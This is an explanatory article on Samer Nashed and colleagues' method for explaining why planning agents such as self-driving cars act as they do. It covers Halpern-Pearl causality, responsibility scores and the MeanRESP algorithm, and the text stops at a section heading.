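# Samer Nashed's work on causal explanations for decisions under uncertainty

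## The question being answered and the ideas it needs

Causal explanation of sequential decisions is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence. It deals with agents that plan a series of actions when the result of each action is partly a matter of chance. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that has stood behind a truck for a long time. A passenger can't tell from the back seat whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for an opportunity to pass it, or dealing with a technical fault. The reason is in the calculation that led the car to stay put, but that calculation may cover a very large number of possible situations, and the passenger probably knows none of the algorithms involved. Nashed and his co-authors propose to treat the calculation as a system of causes and effects,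 and to test which of its inputs made the car wait.

Samer Nashed, the first author, received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2023, advised by Roderic Grupen and Shlomo Zilberstein. He wrote his thesis on robot mapping, but also worked with Zilberstein on ethically compliant planning, which builds moral constraints into an agent's decision problem. He then became a postdoctoral fellow at the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, July 2026), a paper on another subject, still lists that affiliation.

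*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2022 preprint by Nashed, Claudia Goldman, Saaduddin Mahmud and Zilberstein, set out the framework. Goldman was then at General Motors, which may be why the work features cars so often. Two shorter papers followed. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) presented an extended abstract under the same title at a conference on autonomous agents, and the UMass publication list includes a workshop paper with Mahmud as first author, *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior*. The full 62-page article appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2025. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making (Abstract Reprint)*, by Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), reprinted only its abstract for the AAAI-26 conference.

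### The agent's decision problem

The agents reason with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a choice that an agent faces repeatedly. An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the situation, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the immediate reward for that transition. The MDP also includes a probability for each possible starting state and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A state usually consists of several state factors, such as the car's lane, its speed and what the truck is doing. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it cannot be sure which state comes next.

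A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward from every state. If V(s) stands for the best total the agent can expect from state s, then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each next state, weights each result by the probability of reaching that state, and adds up the weighted results. It then takes the action with the largest total. The value of a state therefore depends on the values of the states that can follow it.

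Suppose the car behind the truck has two actions, wait and pass. Every step costs 1 point and γ is 0.8. A clear road ahead has a value of 10, and sitting stuck in the oncoming lane has a value of −20. If the car pulls out, it gets clear with probability 0.8 and gets stuck with probability 0.2. Passing is then worth

0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 10) + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.8 × −20) = 5.6 − 3.4 = 2.2.

If the car waits, there is an even chance that the truck moves off and clears the road. Otherwise, the car faces the same choice again. If waiting is the best action, its value V satisfies V = 0.5 × (−1 + 8) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.8V), which gives V = 5. Since 5 is more than 2.2, the policy is to wait.

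The car would pull out if either of two inputs were different. If the truck moves off only one time in ten, waiting a step is worth about 1.4, while passing is still worth 2.2. If the chance is even, as before, but getting stuck is worth 0 instead of −20, passing is worth 5.4 and waiting is worth 5.16. So even this tiny problem has at least two good answers to the passenger's question: the truck will probably move soon, and getting stuck beside it would be bad.

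### Causes and the "but for" test

A structural causal model provides a formal way to change a number and run the calculation again. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), build such a model from two groups of variables and a set of equations. The exogenous variables describe background conditions that the modeller takes as given, and their values together make up the context. The endogenous variables can be causes or effects, and each has an equation that sets its value from the values of other variables. In their example of a forest fire, one variable represents whether lightning struck, another whether an arsonist lit a match, and a third whether there is a fire. The fire variable is 1 if either of the others is 1. Dry wood and oxygen are part of the context.

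Asking what would have happened without the lightning means setting the lightning variable to 0, regardless of what normally determines it, and leaving every other equation unchanged. The fire then depends only on the match. The equations run in one direction, so setting the fire variable to 0 in the same way would not change the lightning variable.

Nothing in the context can be identified as a cause, so the answer depends partly on how the modeller divides up the variables. Halpern and Pearl accept this and even count it as an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. That question is hard in most applications but much easier here, because the system under study is the agent's own arithmetic, and the Bellman equation is the mechanism that produces the choice, not a guess at it. However, every cause the method finds is a cause within the agent's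 model. If the designers gave the car a wrong probability for the truck moving off, the explanation will correctly cite that probability, because the car based its decision on it.

The oldest test for a cause is the "but for" test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened but for C. It works for the two-action car above, but it fails when two causes are present and each is sufficient alone. If lightning strikes and the arsonist also lights his match, the forest would still burn if either one were removed, so neither passes the test and the fire seems to have no cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that no vote contributed to it.

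An agent's policy can easily contain the same pattern. For example, a car might wait whenever the oncoming lane is occupied or the truck is signalling to move off. If both are true, the "but for" test finds no cause for the waiting, so the passenger gets no explanation even though there are two good ones.

### Weak causes, actual causes and responsibility

Halpern and Pearl repair the test by letting it run under a contingency, that is, with some other variables changed as well. Their definition is the foundation of everything that Nashed and his co-authors build. A set of variables X with values x is a weak cause of an event, in a given context, if two conditions hold:

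1. X really has the values x, and the event really happens.
2. There is a set W of other variables, the witness set, with some values w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that
   - (a) if X takes the values x′ and W takes the values w, the event does not happen; and
   - (b) if X keeps the values x, the event does happen, whether all, some or none of the variables in W take their values from w, and even if one holds any of the remaining variables at the values they actually had.

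To test whether the lightning is a weak cause, we use the match as the witness and set it to unlit. Without lightning there is then no fire, which satisfies (a). With lightning there is a fire whether or not the match is lit, which satisfies (b). So the lightning is a weak cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Setting the match to unlit removes the other sufficient cause, which lets us see that the lightning matters. The waiting car likewise has two weak causes, the occupied lane and the truck's signal.

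An example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophical literature shows most clearly why the remaining variables are held at their actual values. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw passes the test with Billy's throw as the witness. Billy's throw fails with Suzy's as the witness, even though the bottle would survive if neither threw. Condition (b) allows us to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, the bottle stays whole. His throw is therefore not a cause. The condition can separate actual causes from backups in this way only if the model has a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. Without those variables, both throws count as causes.

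In the 2025 article, Nashed and colleagues write that the event must hold for any values of the remaining variables, a far stronger condition that hardly any cause could meet. This looks like a slip of wording, because Nashed and Goldman had earlier given those variables their values in the actual context, as Halpern and Pearl do, and the exact algorithm in the 2025 article does the same.

An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause. In the forest, the lightning and the match together are a weak cause, since removing both prevents the fire. They are not an actual cause, because the lightning alone is a weak cause. This requirement keeps irrelevant events out of an explanation. Without it, Suzy's throwing the rock and sneezing could together count as the cause of the broken bottle.

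Causes of the same event can differ in how much they matter. Chockler and Halpern measure the difference with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event depend on the cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern use "responsibility" in a technical sense that leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which a moral judgement would need.

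Nashed and colleagues write the score as 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. The lightning and the match each score 1/2, as do the two reasons for the car to wait. The two formulas agree when W is as small as possible and every variable in it changes its value. They can differ for larger witness sets. One cause may also have many witness sets, so a working algorithm needs a rule for combining their scores. MeanRESP, the main algorithm in the 2025 article, averages them.

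Lightning and match together need no witness, so the pair has a responsibility score of 1, twice that of either alone. A ranking by responsibility would therefore put the pair first, although it is not an actual cause.

### From a cause to an explanation

A list of causes is still not an explanation that a passenger could use. Nashed and colleagues divide the whole task into four steps, which they drew from a close reading of Tim Miller's 2019 survey of what the social sciences have found about explanation:

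1. Determine the why-question, which means establishing both what the agent did (the fact) and what the person expected instead (the foil): "Why was action *a* taken and not action *a′*?"
2. Find the causes of the fact as against the foil. There may be many, and of different types.
3. Select some of these causes to pass on.
4. Express them in a form that people understand, such as speech, text or images.

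Nashed and his colleagues work mainly on finding causes of four types: current state factors, rewards, outcome probabilities and influential later states. Two user studies are relevant to selecting among these causes. The researchers word the explanations using fixed sentence templates, which they don't claim are better than other phrasings. They assume that another module, or the system's design, has already determined which why-question to answer.

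Much depends on that assumption. People tend to ask for an explanation when what they see conflicts with what they expected, so the foil depends on what the passenger expected. With two actions it is easy to guess, since a passenger who asks why the car is waiting presumably expected it to pass. A real car has more options, and "why are we still here?" could mean "why not pass?" or "why not take another road?", which may have different causes. A driver who is deciding whether to take the wheel may also need a different answer from a passenger who is merely curious. The method can address the suspicion that the car has broken down only if the MDP contains a variable for the car's condition. Without one, it will return the best reasons it can find among the variables it has, which will not include a fault.

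Nashed and colleagues stress a further limit, which the rival methods they discuss share. The method can explain why an agent chose an action, but it cannot explain why an action with uncertain results turned out as it did. Suppose the car in the example pulls out because the truck rarely moves, and the car then gets stuck in the oncoming lane. The method can identify the 0.8 chance of getting clear as a reason for pulling out. It cannot explain why this attempt failed, because the MDP contains only the probability and no variable that determines which result occurs. After an accident, people will usually want to know both why the car pulled out and why it got stuck. To answer the second question, investigators would need a model of the road and the traffic, which the agent's own calculation does not supply.

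## Building a causal model of the agent's choice

Nashed and colleagues use a structural causal model to represent the calculation that turns the agent's inputs into an action, whereas such models usually represent some part of the physical world, such as a forest, a match and a fire. In the truck example, the arrows run from the probability that the truck moves off to the value of waiting, and from there to the choice to wait. The event to be explained is a fact about the policy, namely that π(s) = wait is true and π(s) = pass is false. The model has one such true-or-false variable for each state-action pair.

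The researchers built two models, one for the agent's situation and one for its planning. They decided against putting the whole MDP into a single graph because that would have required more computation without letting them answer any additional questions.

### A different situation, the same policy

The state-factor model holds the policy fixed and changes the situation. Rewards, transition probabilities and the discount factor belong to the context, so none of them can be a cause. The remaining variables form three layers, in which the state factors determine the agent's state and the policy gives the action for that state. To test whether the truck's signal matters, we switch the signal off, find the resulting state and look up its action. Nashed and his co-authors left the context empty in the 2022 preprint, but this makes little difference because the model's equations never use the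 rewards or probabilities.

Looking up an action requires no planning, so the model works for any policy, including a bad one or one stored in a neural network. But the model cannot explain why the policy is as it is.

### A different world, the same situation

The planning model holds the current state fixed and changes the numbers the agent used to compute its policy. Rewards, transition probabilities and the values of states can all be causes, and the Bellman equation connects them. A change to one reward can therefore alter the values of many states and, through them, the action. An example is the earlier finding that the car would pass if getting stuck were worth 0 instead of −20.

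Nashed and colleagues put only the discount factor in the context, reasoning that people are unlikely to consider it a direct cause of behaviour. This is usually reasonable, but an agent may take a small reward now over a larger one later because its discount factor is low, and the model cannot be used to identify that cause. The modeller can also move other variables into the context. Moving all the rewards there, for example, reduces the computation needed but limits the explanations to transition probabilities.

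The article's equation for choosing an action includes only Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′), the expected value of the next state. This is enough if the reward depends only on the current state, because every action then earns the same immediate reward and the discount factor scales all the expected values equally. In general, the agent has to compare the full sums from the Bellman equation, Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

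If two roads lead to the same place and only one has a toll, the shorter equation gives both the same value, while the full equation gives the free road a higher value. The article's robot example requires the full equation because repairing and moving earn different rewards.

With the state-factor model, the agent can say that it acted "because X is true in my current state", while with the planning model it can say that it acted because X is true of its world. A neural network that stores only a policy allows only the first kind of explanation, since it has no readable rewards or probabilities to change.

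### Four types of explanation

Nashed and colleagues sort explanations by the part of the MDP that they cite. The examples below apply their types to the waiting car.

| Type | What it cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State (F) | Current state factors | "The car is waiting because the oncoming lane is occupied." |
| Reward (R) | Rewards | "... because getting stuck in that lane carries a large penalty." |
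| Transition (T) | Outcome probabilities | "... because the truck will probably move soon." |
| Future-state (V) | Influential later states | "... because the road ahead may soon be clear." |

State explanations come from the state-factor model, while reward and transition explanations come from the planning model. This division is a convention from earlier research, in which most methods could produce only one type of explanation. The framework does not require it, and the researchers admit it is hard to justify from first principles.

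Future-state explanations have a weaker basis. The value of a later state is itself a result of the Bellman equation, so anyone who changes it directly makes the equation false. For this type, the researchers therefore replace the formal test for a cause with a measure of influence:

I(s, s′) = |T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)| / |V(s)|

A search starts from the current state, keeps the few most influential next states, and continues from those for a set number of steps. For the waiting car, the clear road has an influence of 0.5 × 10 / 5 = 1, and staying behind the truck has 0.5 × 5 / 5 = 0.5. The oncoming lane has no influence, because the formula follows only the chosen action and waiting never leads there. A future-state explanation can therefore include where waiting may lead, but not the danger that waiting avoids, which a passenger who expected the car to pass may need to hear about. Nashed and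 colleagues list their framework as causal for all four types of explanation, but future-state explanations do not pass Halpern and Pearl's test.

### Layers and horizons

The exact method needs a layered graph, in which every arrow runs from one layer to the next. The candidate causes must be in the top layer and the action in the bottom one. An algorithm can then work backwards from the action, finding causes one layer at a time.

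The state-factor model always has this form, but the planning model may not, because the Bellman equation can be circular. The value of being behind the truck depends partly on itself, since the car may wait and still be behind the truck a step later.

A finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps after which the problem ends, removes this circularity. We make a separate copy of each state for each step, so the value of being behind the truck at step one depends on its value at step two, and so on to the last step. Nashed and colleagues show that any finite-horizon MDP can take this layered form. Their Theorem 1 states that the layered graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the agent's choice of action. They prove it by mapping every node of the layered graph to a node of the original while preserving the arrows.

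Rewards and probabilities can take infinitely many values, so even with the exact method the modeller must first choose a finite list of values to try. All the variables in one candidate cause must also lie in the same layer, which matters because the copying turns one number into many. The penalty for waiting, for example, becomes a separate variable at each step, so the modeller can test what the car would do if the penalty were larger on the third step. To test what it would do if the penalty were always larger, the modeller has to tie the copies to one underlying number. Nashed and colleagues propose doing this for rewards and probabilities that follow a general rule, mainly to save computation.

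Many problems have no fixed end. For these, the researchers choose a horizon, drop every state that the agent cannot reach within it, and delete any arrow that does not lead from a more distant state to a nearer one. One loss is whatever lies beyond the horizon, which matters more the closer the discount factor γ is to 1. A reward ten steps away keeps about 11% of its weight if γ is 0.8 and about 90% if γ is 0.99. The 2022 preprint kept unreachable states in the graph as endpoints, which could still carry some of that distant value. The 2025 pseudocode deletes them, although the accompanying text still describes the endpoints.

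Cutting the graph also removes its loops. In the truck example, the arrow from "behind the truck" to itself disappears. If the missing value counts as zero, waiting appears to be worth 3 instead of 5, which is still better than the 2.2 for passing. But suppose the truck moves off with probability 0.35 instead of 0.5. Waiting is then worth 3.75, so the car waits, but the cut graph values waiting at only 0.35 × 7 + 0.65 × (−1) = 1.8, which makes passing look better. An explanation from that graph would be about an action the car did not take. A modeller can guard against this by checking that the cut graph still produces the agent's actual choice.

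### The robot that kept repairing itself

Nashed and colleagues test both models on a simulated robot in a 9-by-6 grid. The robot's state is its position, its time to failure (0 to 5) and the type of its location (normal, repair point or hazard). It can move up, left or right, or repair itself. Breaking down or entering a hazard earns −10, reaching one of four goals earns that goal's reward, and most other steps earn −1. Movement is predictable except at (5,3), where going left leads to (4,3) with probability 0.6 and otherwise to (4,4), and going right leads to (6,3) with probability 0.01 and otherwise to (6,4).

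The state factors allow 972 combinations, so a full model would need about 3.8 million transition probabilities and as many rewards. The researchers discuss only a handful as candidate causes, mainly the four goal rewards and the two probabilities at (5,3). Unless the table gives other values, the rewards for goals 1 to 4 are 80, −50, −40 and 100. The number after each cause is its responsibility score.

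| Scenario and type | Position, time to failure | Settings | Action | Causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, state | (5,1), 5 | Repair earns 2 | Repair | Location is a repair point (0.64) |
| 4, state | (4,3), 2 | Repair earns −1; goal 2 pays 90 | Left | Time to failure (0.85), position (0.68), normal location (0.60) |
| 5, reward | (5,3), 3 | Repair earns −1 | Left | Goal 3's reward (0.55), goal 1's reward (0.30) |
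| 6, reward | (5,3), 3 | Repair earns 2 | Left | Goal 3's reward (0.55) |
| 7, transition | (5,3), 3 | Repair earns −1; goals pay 80, 80, 70, 100 | Left | Chance of reaching (6,3) when going right (0.66) |
| 9, future-state | (5,3), 3 | Repair earns −1 | Left | Paths to goal 1 |

In scenario 4, the robot goes left towards a repair point at (3,3) instead of taking a direct route to the 90 points at goal 2, because it would break down on the direct route. The time to failure is therefore the highest-scoring cause. The normal location also counts as a cause, presumably because the robot would repair itself on the spot if (4,3) were a repair point. But (4,3) is never a repair point on this map, so the test relies on the policy's entry for a state that the robot can't be in.

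In scenario 5, the researchers look for the rewards that cause the robot to go left. Going right almost always leads towards goal 3, which has a reward of −40. The robot would go right if goal 3's reward were high enough or goal 1's were low enough, so both rewards are causes. Goal 2's reward has too little effect to change the choice on its own. Goal 4's reward is not a cause either, but only because the researchers limit rewards to between −100 and 100, and it is already at the maximum. With a higher limit it would become a cause, since even a 1% chance of a large enough reward would make going right worthwhile. The list of causes therefore depends on the range of alternatives the modeller allows.

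Scenario 6 changes only the reward for a repair, from −1 point to 2. The robot still goes left, so this step looks the same to an observer, but goal 1's reward is no longer a cause. The robot now plans to go to the repair point at (3,3) and repair itself again and again, so it will never visit goal 1. If γ were 0.99, endless repairs would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200 points, more than any goal. Nashed and colleagues present this as an example of their method revealing a badly specified objective. The designer presumably wanted the robot to look after itself on the way to a goal, but the reward made repeated repairs worth more than reaching one.

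However, the method does not point to the repair reward. It reports that the robot went left because goal 3 has a reward of −40, which is true but doesn't suggest a fault. To find the fault, a designer has to notice that goal 1 is missing from the list and ask why. Asking about the repair itself would probably be more direct, because lowering the repair reward could make the robot leave the repair point. Scenario 1 also hints at the fault, since the robot repairs itself there even though its time to failure is already 5, the maximum. If a repair only resets that time to 5, the robot returns to the state it started from, and a fixed policy will make it repair itself forever.

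In scenario 9, the future-state search selects the paths to goal 1, although going left is more likely to lead to goal 2. Ignoring step costs and discounting, goal 1 contributes 0.4 × 80 = 32 and goal 2 contributes 0.6 × (−50) = −30. These are nearly equal in size, so the result depends on how the search treats the minus sign. Nashed and colleagues drop the absolute values from the influence formula when a problem has both good and bad states, and they concede that this makes the scores harder to interpret.

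The scores are best used as rankings, because some of them cannot come from the algorithm as printed. The algorithm scores a factor by the share of its possible values that would change the action. The score of 0.66 in scenario 7 fits this rule. Going left earns 80 either way, and going right earns more than 80 once the chance of reaching goal 4 instead of goal 3 exceeds one third, so two thirds of the possible probabilities would change the action. But a factor's actual value can never change the action, so the time to failure, which has six values, can't score above 5/6, or about 0.83, yet the article reports 0.85. For the three-valued location type, the algorithm could give 2/3 or 1/3 but not the reported 0.64 or 0.60. The researchers may have used another version of the algorithm.

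### Other things to model

The planning model requires an agent that plans with explicit rewards and probabilities, but many agents learn by trial and error and never store such numbers. For these agents, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, model how actions affect the environment. A person draws a graph of which variables influence which others, and regression models learn the strength of each influence while the agent trains. In their example from the strategy game StarCraft II, a user asks why the agent did not build barracks. The answer is that it is better to build a supply depot to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

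*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the hand-made graph as the method's shortcoming. Madumal and colleagues had already argued that the direction of an influence is much easier to specify than its strength, and that it can be checked against data. A more serious difficulty is that the graph describes the environment and not the agent's reasoning, so it may supply a good reason for an action even if that reason played no part in the agent's choice. They partly address this by testing whether their model can predict the agent's next action. Their approach suits a learned agent in a setting with a few well-understood variables. If the agent's MDP is available, modelling the agent's calculation is safer.

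Neither approach explains why the car got stuck after it pulled out. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) address questions of that kind in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They model a sequence of events involving several agents, each with an incomplete view, and ask which agents' actions caused the outcome. To replay the events with one action changed, they need to know how the chance events would have turned out. They therefore treat each chance event as the fixed result of a hidden noise variable and keep the noise as it was in the actual run. However, many such models fit the same probabilities but give different results for what would have happened, so the answer depends on an extra assumption that no amount of data from the MDP can settle.

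Causes are also harder to define when there are several agents. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because the poison would have killed him without it. But the assassin would not have added the poison if the bodyguard had not added the antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for how agents respond to one another. In simulated card games, correcting for such cases changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. Their approach is the better choice for an accident investigation, where the aim is to find out who contributed to a result.

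*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA, a system that finds causes through simulation instead of a fixed causal graph. CEMA starts from a moment before the action, simulates many possible futures, and identifies what correlates with the action across them. If a self-driving car changes lanes mainly in the futures where the vehicle ahead slows down, CEMA ranks the slowing high as a cause. It also compares the car's average rewards with and without the lane change to show what the car gained by it.

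Gyevnar and colleagues cite Nashed's model and object that a structural causal model of a busy, changing scene is hard to keep understandable, may grow too large to analyse, and may need frequent rebuilding. The last two points are fair. Nashed and colleagues build a new graph whenever the agent enters a new state, and they describe their worst-case computing bounds as apparently intractable, although they find that simple approximations help in practice. The first objection is weaker, because a passenger never has to see the graph. CEMA has its own weakness, because correlations across simulations can mislead. If two cars both brake for a red light, one car's braking will predict the other's without causing it. CEMA is more practical for heavy traffic when a good simulator is available, while Nashed's method is preferable when someone needs to know which number in the agent's own plan was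 decisive.

Nashed's model has so far drawn little detailed response. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and calls for a single taxonomy covering planning, reinforcement learning and robotics. It distinguishes explanations of an agent's decisions, of its algorithm and of its environment. Nashed's framework spans these categories because it uses the algorithm's calculation to explain a decision and can cite the agent's picture of the environment as the reason. The survey mentions Madumal's work as an example of causal models but does not discuss Nashed's, although he presented it at the 2024 seminar that led to the survey.

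Like other methods criticized for the same limit, Nashed's state explanations show which features influenced an action but not how the action serves the agent's long-term aims. Reward and future-state explanations partly overcome this limit. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the seminar report by Baier, Keane and colleagues, also faults many methods for explaining only isolated actions, as all four of Nashed's types do. For example, each repair by the robot at the repair point has a sensible explanation, because it earns 2 points and prevents a breakdown. The problem is the endless series of repairs, and a person has to think to ask about it.

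## Finding the causes and scoring them

The exact method for layered graphs doesn't rank the weak causes it finds, and it is too slow for most problems. So Nashed and colleagues run most of their experiments with MeanRESP, which finds causes and scores them in the same pass. They wanted a score that is positive for every cause and zero for everything else, falls as the witness set grows, and rises with the number of alternative values that would change the agent's action.

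### A score borrowed from bank loans

MeanRESP adapts RESP, a score that Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) devised in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* for classifiers, such as a program that grants or refuses loans. Suppose the program refuses Alice a loan, and we want to score her number of recent credit inquiries. We keep her other details, redraw that number at random from the population of applicants, and work out the probability that the program would now grant the loan. If the probability is above zero, it is the score. If it is zero, we also change one other detail, such as her age, in a way that leaves the refusal in place. We then redraw the number of inquiries again and divide the new probability by 2. If one extra change is not enough, we make two and divide by 3, and so on.

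The extra details form the witness set. RESP uses the smallest witness set that works, with whichever values give the highest score. A later restatement, *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), keeps this rule.

The random redraw prevents a feature from scoring high because of one unusual alternative. Bertossi and colleagues imagine an applicant who was born in Luxembourg, otherwise matches Alice, and got the loan. Alice's birthplace then passes the formal test for a cause, but it is a poor explanation and has a tiny RESP score, because almost any other birthplace would also have led to a refusal.

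MeanRESP averages over all witness sets of a given size, while RESP uses only the best one. MeanRESP also treats all possible values of a variable as equally likely and can score sets of variables as well as single ones.

### The steps of the algorithm

MeanRESP starts with a list of variables, a policy and the current state. For each candidate set of variables X, it does the following:

1. Set the witness size to 0.
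2. List every witness set of that size with every combination of values it could take, including the actual ones.
3. For each combination, leave X as it is and change all or any part of the witness set to the listed values. If the action ever changes, the combination contributes nothing, but it still counts in the average.
4. If the action never changes, keep the witness set at the listed values and try every alternative for X. Record the share of X's possible values that change the action.
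5. Average these shares over all the combinations, and divide by 1 plus the witness size.
6. If the result is above zero, X is a weak cause with that score. If not, increase the witness size by one and return to step 2.

Step 3 checks condition (b) of Halpern and Pearl's definition, and step 4 checks condition (a). After each change to the rewards or outcome probabilities, the agent has to plan again, which takes far longer than looking up an action.

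### Why the car braked

Suppose a car brakes if it is moving and there is either an obstacle or a red light. All three conditions are true, so it brakes.

"Moving" needs no witness. One of its two values, "not moving", would change the action, so it scores 1/2. Removing the obstacle alone changes nothing, because the light is still red. The algorithm therefore tries witness sets of one variable, either "moving" or "red light". Each has two values, which makes four combinations, and only the one in which the light is not red reveals the obstacle as a cause. There, one of the obstacle's two values changes the action. The average over the four combinations is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and dividing by 2 for the witness gives 1/16.

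| Candidate | Witness size | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle | 1 | (1/4 × 1/2) / 2 | 0.0625 |
| Red light | 1 | (1/4 × 1/2) / 2 | 0.0625 |
| Obstacle and red light | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Moving and obstacle | 0 | 2/4 | 0.5 |
| Moving and red light | 0 | 2/4 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 5/8 | 0.625 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives "moving" a responsibility of 1 and each of the other two factors 1/2, a ratio of two to one. Under MeanRESP the ratio is eight to one, because only a quarter of the witness combinations reveal the obstacle.

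All three factors together score highest, although a passenger learns the least from that set about what mattered. As with the lightning and the match, the pair "obstacle and red light" also outscores its members, here by four to one. A separate algorithm removes such non-minimal sets by sorting the weak causes by size and deleting any that contains a smaller one, which here leaves the three single factors. Ranking MeanRESP's output without this filter tends to favour large sets.

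The scores also depend on how the modeller records each variable. If the state gives the car's speed as one of ten values, only one of which is zero, the score for speed is 0.1 instead of 0.5, although the car behaves as before. Nashed and colleagues treat dividing by the number of possible values as optional, but without it, variables with many values gain an advantage.

They also describe two ways to treat witness sizes. In their text, MeanRESP counts witness sets of every size, but in their pseudocode it stops at the smallest size that works, as in the steps above. Averaging over all three sizes would lower the score for "moving" to about 0.29 and the obstacle's score to about 0.035. The order stays the same in this example, but the researchers warn that the choice can shift the relative scores.

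### "Why brake and not drive on?"

The passenger asks why the car braked when he expected it to drive on, but step 4 counts a change from braking to any other action. Nashed and colleagues do include the expected action when they define the event as "brake is true and drive on is false". With a fixed policy that gives one action per state, the second condition is redundant, because a car that brakes is not driving on. "Why brake and not drive on?" and "why brake and not change lanes?" therefore get the same causes and scores.

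This can produce a useless answer. Suppose the car stays parked if it is not moving, and drives on if it is moving and the way is clear. If a passenger asks why it braked instead of driving on, the single factor with the highest score is that it was moving, which tells the passenger little.

For the expected action to matter, step 4 would have to count only changes that result in that action. "Moving" would then score 0, because a stationary car stays parked whatever else changes, while the obstacle and the red light would still score 0.0625. The change to the code is small, but Halpern and Pearl's definition requires only that the event would fail to happen, so the proof that MeanRESP's positive scores correspond exactly to weak causes would no longer apply as it stands. The second half of the event could also matter if the policy allowed several actions in one state, since "brake" would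 then not rule out "drive on".

### Two definitions of a cause

Halpern and Pearl published their original definition of a cause in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and MeanRESP can use either. Step 3 uses the updated definition, which requires the action to stay the same when any part of the witness set is changed. The original requires this only when the whole set is changed.

Suppose a car brakes if the light is red, or if a pedestrian is close and stepping into the road. The light is red and a pedestrian is close, but she is standing still. Under the original definition, her closeness is a cause of the braking. The witness is a situation in which the light is green and she steps out. The car still brakes, and it would not if she were further away. Under the updated definition, we must also try turning the light green while she stands still. The car then drives on, so her closeness is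 not a cause. The updated definition gives a passenger the better explanation.

The pseudocode for the version that supports both definitions contains an error. It adds to the score when the action stays the same after the candidate changes, but the formulas and the main algorithm count the cases where the action changes.

### Sampling instead of listing

The number of combinations grows quickly. If a state has eight factors with 20 values each, a single factor has 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible witness settings. Nashed and colleagues offer a sampled version that draws candidate sets, witness sets and values at random and can limit the witness size. *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior* (Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues, 2023) began the analysis of the sampled version's errors, and the 2025 article extends it.

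The sampled version produces no false positives. A score rises above zero only when a draw satisfies the whole definition, and one such draw is enough to prove that the candidate is a weak cause. It can miss causes, however. If a cause has a true score of ρ, the chance of missing it after n independent draws is at most

(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

For ρ = 0.3 and n = 10, this is about 3%. Low-scoring causes need more draws. For the obstacle in the braking example, the limit is 52% after 10 draws and about 0.2% after 100.

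This guarantee doesn't cover causes that need a larger witness set than the limit allows, because no number of draws will find them. Bertossi and colleagues allowed RESP only one witness variable when they applied it to 1,020 people whom a credit model had classed as high-risk, and it found no explanation for 101 of them. Raising the limit takes more computation, because step 3 tries every subset of the witness set and each added variable doubles the number of checks.

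Estimating a score takes many more draws than finding a cause. Nashed and colleagues show that the estimate misses the true score ρ by √(ερ) or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−εn/3k), where n is the number of draws, k is the number of variables outside the candidate set, and ε sets the size of the error. For "moving", where ρ is 0.5 and k is 2, five draws are enough to find the cause with a probability above 95%. By the formula, about 1,100 draws guarantee an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This bound is conservative, so fewer draws will often be enough.

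Nashed and colleagues compared sampled results with exact ones in 60 states of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The estimated scores soon came close to the exact ones, but the order of the causes took longer to settle, probably because many scores are nearly equal and a small error can swap two causes. A wrong order matters if a passenger hears only the top two or three causes.

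In another test, they explained one output of a classifier trained on the voting records of members of the US Congress, with 16 votes as inputs. After 10 samples, the top two causes were correct. After 95, the top five causes were in the right order.

### How run time grows

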